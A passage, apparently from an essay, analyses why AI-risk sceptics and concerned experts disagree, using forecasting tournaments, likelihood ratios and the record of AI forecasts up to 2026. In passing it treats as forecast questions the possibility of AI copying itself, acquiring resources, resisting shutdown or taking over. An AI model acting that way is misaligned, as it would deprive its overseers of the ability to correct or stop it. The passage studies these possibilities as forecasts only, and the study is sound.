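where p is a compromise between their estimates of how likely C is. (It comes from multiplying their two odds and taking the square root.) A positive result means that they should expect to disagree less, and a negative one that they should expect to disagree more.

The best question by this measure was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test environment. Two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (a concerned expert), illustrate the calculation.

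| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators conclude this | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Yael's forecast would move a distance of 0.0066 if the answer were yes and 0.0016 if it were no. Weighting each distance by the probability of that answer gives a value of information of 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.234 to Yael on the same scale, so the answer to the METR question is worth about 1.4% as much. For Blake, whose forecast hardly depends on the answer, the value is less than one millionth.

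For Blake and Yael, p is 22.2%, so their expected disagreement after an answer is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.467. This is about 0.026 below the present 0.493, a reduction of 5.35% when calculated from unrounded figures. With the same weighting, the gap between their forecasts falls from 22.7 to about 21.7 percentage points. They were the median pair among the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned expert, and no other question that the researchers followed up in depth reduced disagreement more.

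The figure is so small partly because the two would move in the same direction, as Ruth and Tom did. A yes would widen the gap to 30 points, and they converge only if the answer is no and Yael becomes slightly less worried. A sceptic with a low forecast also can't expect to move far. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because their present forecast would then have to be higher. And an answer in 2030 leaves another seventy years in which a catastrophe could happen.

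The 5% is also low partly because the measure weights each answer by how likely people think it is, and the median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance. If it happened, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned expert would stay at 25%, so the ratio between their odds would fall from 333 to 33. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the question's value to the sceptics using the concerned experts' estimate of how likely the finding was, the value rose about 120-fold. The sceptics could therefore change their minds a lot if the finding occurred, even though the expected figure is only 5%.

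Some answers would drive the groups further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned expert's estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. Both groups thought this unlikely, so the most probable result was that the researchers would not halve their estimates, and the concerned experts would become a little more worried while the sceptics' forecasts stayed the same.

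The median concerned expert gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic's forecast was below the lowest forecast from a concerned expert. But both groups were split on how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten participants thought it would raise the risk and eight thought it would lower it, with members of both groups on each side. The other four, all sceptics, thought it would make no difference. Some of those who thought it would lower the risk reasoned that a world that had survived such growth must have learned to control its AI.

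Several questions that commentators argue about hardly affected anyone's forecast, including whether American growth would average 4% up to 2030 and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems. If AI solved one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. One question was about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned experts' median answer was that these would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the 25% the group started with, because some people thought early disasters would force governments to act. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned experts had also predicted that new policies would barely affect their forecasts, but three of them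 lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political reaction to AI.

Unclear wording made this worse. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about whether researchers would demonstrate it in four published examples had no value to the median person in either group. One concerned expert complained that the answer depended entirely on who was judging. People may also have interpreted the same question differently. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person might imagine a system holding off a government, while a sceptic might imagine a minor lab result that only technically meets the definition. They would then give different likelihood ratios even if they would react identically to the same real event.

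With only 11 people in each group, chance also affects the rankings. The organisers drew new random samples from their participants to see how often the order changed. For the sceptics, the order of most questions was largely due to chance. The METR question's lead is more reliable, since it was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its quick and careful versions together.

### How soon, and how bad

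The participants agreed on the question that most of this dispute has been about so far. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned expert 88%, that by 2100 people would develop "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

If a catastrophe of this kind requires powerful AI, dividing the probability of catastrophe by these figures gives the risk once such AI exists, which is about 23% for the concerned median and 0.13% for the sceptical one. The first is still about 170 times the second, as it was before the division. This is only a rough check, because the medians may belong to different people. Doubt about whether machines can match human thinking therefore explains essentially none of the gap between these two groups.

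The organisers asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned experts' median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

In follow-up interviews, the sceptics gave reasons that partly explain the 405-year gap. They thought that even very capable AI would leave a long tail of important tasks to people, as self-driving cars did for years, and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought that societies might choose not to use the AI they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, compared with 4% for the median concerned expert.

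At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: AI causing human extinction, cutting the population to less than half its 2023 level, or pushing people's median rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
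| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.) Over the whole period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome and the concerned experts gave 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues took this as substantial evidence that much of the disagreement is about timing. That seems at least partly right, since someone who gives a 30% chance that AI will eventually ruin human life is sceptical only about it happening this century.

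The agreement comes partly from the milder outcomes on the list, though. Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% before 2100 is the risk of a smaller population or a miserable one. The medians for the different ways AI might cause extinction by 2100 add up to about 0.06% for the sceptics and 15.5% for the concerned experts, which is more than 200 times as high. The groups also disagree about outcomes that leave survivors. The median concerned expert gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

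One sceptic thought the response to such a disaster should be the same whether its chance was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. Several others considered themselves worried about AI and disliked being called sceptics. The two groups may therefore have been closer on some practical questions than in their forecasts.

### Slow change, and trust in long arguments

The same starting assumptions kept coming up across topics. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so new technology takes decades to spread and people have time to respond. The concerned experts started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity had lasted for hundreds of thousands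 of years, while the concerned experts applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

These are priors in the ordinary sense, and each comes from a choice of reference class. But the groups also differed about how much weight to give arguments as evidence. The sceptics doubted that anyone could forecast the future by reasoning through many steps, and several said that reality tends to overwhelm theory. If by 2030 someone found a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had studied it carefully agreed should work in principle, the median concerned expert's risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic, who thought such a solution as unlikely as the concerned experts did, would not change their estimate.

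Each group also trusted its own kind of person. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned experts, it was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. Participants probably expected that people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only if they saw something convincing. But someone who thinks the other side reasons badly has reason to discount whatever changes the other side's mind.

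One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the project couldn't determine whether concerned experts trust long arguments in general or only this one about AI. If they accept such arguments on most subjects, they have a general method, good or bad, but if they accept them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that the difference between the two groups comes from the positions themselves. Nobody has ever built AGI or an AI that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can point to the record, while a worried person has to explain why the future will be different, and any such explanation will be theoretical. A third accepted this but replied that positions which need long arguments are usually wrong, and that an argument which fails to persuade good forecasters is probably not good enough.

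The third reader has a point, but it depends on the superforecasters' record, which mostly covers questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone forecasts technological change well over many decades. The earlier tournament offers a hint about whether the trait is general. Experts there also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to extinction from nuclear weapons and from engineered or natural disease, but the difference was much larger for AI. That suggests a general difference in outlook plus something specific to AI. A proper test would ask the same people about long arguments on unrelated subjects.

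A study using a very different method gives a similar picture of where the disagreement lies. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to analyse what guests had said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The models broke each opinion into premises and sorted them into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one to find the premises that conflicted, leaving out any conflict that would disappear once another was settled.

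| Type of premise | Share of these basic conflicts | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Speakers spent much of their time on current facts but seldom disagreed about them. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, agree on the state of the technology, and neither thinks extinction acceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, and Yampolskiy answers that a species cannot recover from extinction.

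Values accounted for a much larger share of the conflicts, about a third, when guests talked about AI companions, though there were so few arguments on that subject that the excess over what was expected could be chance. Koçak and colleagues think new evidence and research could narrow the disagreement over existential risk as long as it hasn't become a matter of identity.

In the podcasts, both pessimistic and optimistic arguments about AI relied on long chains of reasoning. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, a statistically reliable but small difference. An optimist who says that countermeasures will keep up is also making a prediction that depends on several steps, even if it sounds like common sense.

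The study is limited because Fridman chose the guests, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but language models also did the harder job of deciding which premises conflicted and why. The five types don't include priors, so LeCun's point about countermeasures counts as a current fact, although it functions as a base rate.

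### How much of the gap comes from priors

Rosenberg and colleagues explain why the two groups did not converge. The groups started with different priors and then got very little new evidence about AI, because eight weeks of discussion mostly supplied arguments. Nearly the whole gap came from priors, in the sense that it existed on the first day and most of it remained on the last. But those priors already reflected years of earlier evidence.

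None of the studies collected likelihood ratios, so they can't show how much of the disagreement would remain if both groups gave the same weight to the same evidence and arguments. A rough calculation with made-up likelihood ratios shows how the gap could divide between priors and evidence. The final medians differ by a factor of 208 in odds. If the concerned experts gave the theoretical case for worry a likelihood ratio of 20 and the sceptics gave it 2, that would account for a factor of 10. Priors would then have to account for the remaining factor of 21, a little over half the gap on a logarithmic scale.

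Temperament may explain part of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more fully than the concerned experts, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned experts were more open to new experiences. Nobody tested the participants' personalities, but if such traits do matter, Hanson's argument about temperament would apply to both groups.

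The sceptics' answers suggest that their priors were less fixed than their forecasts made them look. Eighty hours of argument raised their median forecast from 0.10% to 0.12%, but they said a single finding by METR would have raised it to 1%. A tenfold increase from one demonstration is large for people who expect the world to change slowly, and it means that the gap between them and the worried experts depends heavily on what AI systems actually do.

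## How each side's expectations have compared with AI progress since 2022

AI has mostly improved faster than either side forecast. The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which led to the adversarial collaboration. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Some of the questions came due within three years, and the organisers wanted to know whether the people who forecast those accurately held any particular view of the long-run risks.

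By mid-2025, 38 forecasting questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
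| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The last column is the likelihood ratio for the claim that the experts understood AI progress better against the claim that the superforecasters did. Someone who thought the two claims equally likely before the Olympiad should afterwards have put the probability that the experts understood it better at 79%.

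Neither group did well, though. A forecaster who gave the Olympiad gold a 50% chance would have assigned it nearly 6 times the probability that the experts did, and about 22 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

### Why the ratios don't multiply

The four ratios multiply to about 65, which would take the same person from 50% to 98.5%. Multiplying them is correct only if the four results were independent, and they weren't, because rapid, general improvement in language models drove all four. A superforecaster who had seen the MATH score would have raised their MMLU forecast before anyone ran the test.

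Suppose, for illustration, that both groups think AI progress will be either fast, making each result 90% likely, or slow, making each 2% likely. To match the averages in the table, the experts must give fast progress a probability of about 26%, and the superforecasters about 9%. All four results together are then only 2.9 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', little more than the 2.5 times for a single average result. The first result provides most of the evidence about whether progress is fast or slow, and the other three mainly confirm it. The right figure is probably somewhere between 2.9 and 65, but nobody can work it out from forecasts that treat each result separately.

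The experts also look better when judged only on AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that specialists are optimistic about whatever technology they study, and that AI happened to be a case where the optimism was justified.

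AI specialists do not always expect faster progress than generalists. The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran contests in 2021 and 2022 on future MATH and MMLU scores. Forecasters predicted too little progress, and experts predicted even less, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

### Short-run accuracy and long-run fear

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. The sceptic's instinct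 that the near future will look like the present has generally been reliable, but it has done badly on AI benchmarks since 2022.

The tournament's organisers found no link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor concerned experts can therefore say that the more accurate forecasters tended to share their view of the risk.

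The finding is limited because the accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons, and because forecasting 2025 well may take different skills from forecasting 2100 well. Some of the next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, so the sceptical side would gain very little support from being right.

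### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has moved

In June 2025 the same institute began regularly asking AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Repeating a question shows how people change their minds, which a single tournament can't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves.

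Respondents in the first wave forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9, and the rise of humans level 10. The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included the same question, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers.

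| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. In 2025 the level that superforecasters most often rated likeliest was credit cards, and by 2026 it was electricity. Bayes' rule would predict their larger shift, since they had given fast progress a lower probability and so should update more when it happened. Still, over nine months of rapid progress, about three-quarters of people stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one, and 11% fell by more than one.

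The eighth wave also asked about AGI, which the organisers defined as a commercial system that beats a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

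Those dates assume AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, a median of 2050 implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the median probability and the median date may come from different people. The experts' lower quartile, 2039, implies about a 20% chance by then. The superforecasters, who in 2022 had expected the least progress, now gave slightly earlier dates than the experts on both the AGI question and one about software tasks.

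The panel has still underestimated AI's scores on some tests. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out, however, that the set contained 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages made it look.

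### Trouble with the wording

One of the panel's questions, which drew heavy criticism, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought this was far too much progress for the lowest option and complained that panelists could not choose less. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to pick the closest scenario, so the slow one also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

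The other complaint was that the institute misinterpreted the answers. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the average expert's answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. Someone certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. The blogger titotal analysed the error at length, and the institute revised its wording, according to a note under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question also depends on what the panel will agree, but it asks directly for the probability of a majority, so it avoids this mistake.

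Wording can greatly change people's answers when probabilities are small. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, far more than the factor of 200 between Ruth and Tom.

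### What faster progress does to forecasts of catastrophe

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller harms. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

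So a forecaster who had expected slow progress, and then learned that it would be rapid, might multiply their risk estimate by about five. Suppose Tom's estimate works this way, and the record since 2022 raises his probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. His estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 0.19%. He would have been badly wrong about the pace of AI but would remain almost as sceptical about catastrophe, which fits the tournament's finding that the two kinds of forecast have little to do with each other.

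### Forecasts for 2025

The worried side has also made forecasts that can be checked. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI later compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

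| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
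| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts are good, and much better than the tournament's, but they cover only one year, and in most cases the forecasters could extend an existing trend. They did worse on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", and it did. Many had doubted that a model could help people with little training make such weapons.

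This record is less useful for the dispute over AGI than it looks, because people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected them later. Erdil is the standard example of why. He could agree with *AI 2027* about next year's test scores and still expect AGI decades later, because he thought the scores were a poor guide to it. If that shared forecast proved right, it would not favour either view of when AGI will arrive.

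### Todd's scoring, and the forecasts that ran ahead

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

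In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. He traced part of the error to how he read test scores. He had expected a rise from 2% to 4% to be followed by one from 10% to 12%, when steady progress on a logarithmic scale would give 10% to 20%. He had also assumed a rate of progress between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024, but AI stayed on the faster one.

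Forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Claude and Alpöge followed in November with a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Zvi, *AI #196*). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had expected anything like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

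Todd's scoring is probably slightly biased towards his conclusion, because forecasts that are too slow can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too fast. Suppose someone forecast in 2025 that AI would reach a certain level by the end of 2026. If AI got there in April, the forecast was proved too slow that month, but it couldn't be proved too fast until the end of December. Todd acknowledges that his own guess of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may still turn out too high.

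Several prominent forecasts ran ahead of events. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later told Dwarkesh Patel that this had happened at Anthropic, and that people had read too much into the prediction. The blogger Zvi, who is sympathetic to Amodei on most of this, still counts it as clearly wrong in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). *AI 2027* was also slightly too fast. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario, but the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

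The most famous failed forecast is Hinton's 2016 prediction that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he called this "way early". He explained that cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had modelled the whole profession on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but interpret scans. The columnist takes his error as a lesson against regulating AI, which hardly follows. Hinton was wrong about the technology's effect on the job but roughly right about its abilities, since by his count about a hundred systems for reading scans now have federal approval.

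Specialists have also revised their forecasts in both directions within a few months. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a safety researcher moved towards later dates because unusually fast progress in 2025, which had seemed quite plausible, had not happened. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a forecaster now at METR found only weeks later that software predictions made on January 14, 2026 were much too conservative.

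Most people forecasting AI progress would have done better to express more uncertainty. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer to questions such as how high AI would place in a programming contest. On that question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on every other question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who didn't.

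### Patel's change of mind

Patel had long been cautious, arguing that AI systems that can't learn on the job would be much less useful than their test scores implied. He changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

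Patel cites evidence that AI already speeds up work inside AI companies, but he was also strongly influenced by its progress in mathematics. He recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won Olympiad gold in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Ord has objected that these systems prove things without asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel answers that they solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works.

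Patel had once expected Olympiad gold to settle the matter. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalled asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, three years earlier whether an AI that won it wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson said it would be another benchmark, and he was right. He had given the result a low likelihood ratio in advance, meaning he thought it would be weak evidence of AGI. That is more honest than dismissing an achievement after it happens, as sceptics are often accused of doing.

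Patel could have reversed his view without overwhelming evidence. If he gave superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance in the spring and gives it 60% now (he hasn't published such figures), the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 6. Someone who began at 1% and found the evidence equally strong would now be at about 6%, and would probably still be sceptical.

Others changed their views at around the same time, many of them after METR researchers spent three months inside Anthropic and reported on its pace. Christiano, long associated with the view that AI would advance gradually, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks many people should have made them months earlier, since nothing in METR's report should have surprised them. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration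 raised a forecast for much the same reason.

The two ends of this debate are closer than they were. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil puts it at 20%, and that neither considers the difference huge. Their odds differ by a factor of at least 4, while the medians in the 2023 study, on a different question, differed by a factor of 208.

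### How those who stress slow adoption read the record

Many sceptics accept nearly all of this. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first was clearly correct, and that this makes the absence of growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life more puzzling. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of its effects.

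In March 2026, Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent AGI had always been wrong. He is right about people who named a date that has passed, but his claim is much less fair to those who predicted 2030. His own dismissal of Schmidt shows that sceptics' predictions need to be scored too.

Hanania's puzzle counts only against forecasts that growth or job losses would have appeared by now, and few people made such forecasts. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and most of the forecasters he compared himself with agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades. The ordinary economic figures of 2026 are about as likely on either view (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The same figures would be strong evidence against a prediction of mass unemployment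 by 2026.

The adoption figures that do separate the two sides modestly favour those who expect transformative AI. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. That is about 0.1% of world output, so sceptics who think of AI as the new electricity can accept all these figures, but they can't say that adoption has been slower than expected. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes part of the sceptics' case. Replying to a reader who uses AI every day at work and saw nothing like a coming explosion, Patel agreed that it is wrong to look at a system like GPT-6 and expect it to automate all white-collar work.

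## Methods for making the disagreement productive

Patel granted his reader's point about GPT-6 and kept his own forecast. Whether an exchange like that achieves anything depends on what the two people want, and people who argue about AI often fail to distinguish three goals. They may want to bring their probabilities closer together. They may want to know which claims they dispute and how much of the gap each claim explains. Or they may want a policy that both can accept, which may require neither of the first two, since Ruth, at 20%, and Tom, at 0.1%, can back the same safety rule.

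Judged by convergence, the 2023 adversarial collaboration failed, but as a map it did rather well.

| Method | What the parties put in | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging likelihood ratios | How strongly each piece of evidence bears on the claim | A map, and convergence if they hold different evidence |
| Double crux | The claims that would change their minds | A map, and convergence if they can test the crux |
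| Restating the other side's case | An account of the other view that its holders accept | A map |
| Conditional trees | Forecasts that depend on nearer events | A map now, and perhaps convergence once the events happen or don't |
| Bets | Money, at agreed odds | A public record, and sometimes convergence |
| Joint statements | Claims that both sides will sign | Policies |
| Adversarial collaboration | An experiment that both accept in advance | Convergence, where such an experiment is possible |

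### Exchanging likelihood ratios

If Ruth says her probability is 71%, Tom can't tell whether she has seen alarming evidence or was worried all along. He learns more from her likelihood ratio, which he can combine with his own prior.

Two people can exchange likelihood ratios by choosing one piece of evidence, writing down their own ratios for it with the two probabilities behind each, and comparing them. If the ratios match, the remaining gap comes from somewhere else, usually their priors. If the ratios differ, they can argue about something specific, such as how often a harmless system would fail a given test.

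People can also use likelihood ratios to pool evidence that only one of them has seen. Suppose Ruth has watched a worrying test inside a company and gives it a ratio of 10. Tom has spent a year watching firms struggle to get any use from AI agents, and gives that a ratio of 1/2. If they trust each other's judgement, both multiply their prior odds by 5, which takes Ruth from 20% to 56% and Tom from 0.1% to 0.5%. If they had instead averaged the probabilities each had reached alone, both would have ended at about 36%, which doesn't match either prior updated on all the evidence. Their odds still differ by a factor of 250, but they now know that the whole gap comes from their priors.

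The most common mistake is to count the same evidence twice, as Ruth and Tom would if both their likelihood ratios came from the same company's test. Hindsight is also a problem, because almost anyone can persuade themselves after an event that they had expected it. Writing down the ratios for both a yes and a no beforehand helps prevent this. Vague impressions, such as "progress feels fast", don't provide a ratio.

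Conditional forecasts also give ratios, found by dividing a person's odds after an event by their odds before it. On the 2023 question about AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, the implied ratio was 1.1 for Blake, 1.5 for Yael, 10 for the median sceptic and 1 for the median concerned expert. Someone with a ratio of 1 thinks AI is equally likely to have those abilities whether or not things end badly. So the typical sceptic thought the finding would be much stronger evidence of catastrophe than the typical concerned expert did, a difference that is hard to spot in their final probabilities.

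### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure called double crux. One person believes some claim A and the other denies it. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about, such that the believer would give up A on learning that B was false and the denier would accept A on learning that B was true.

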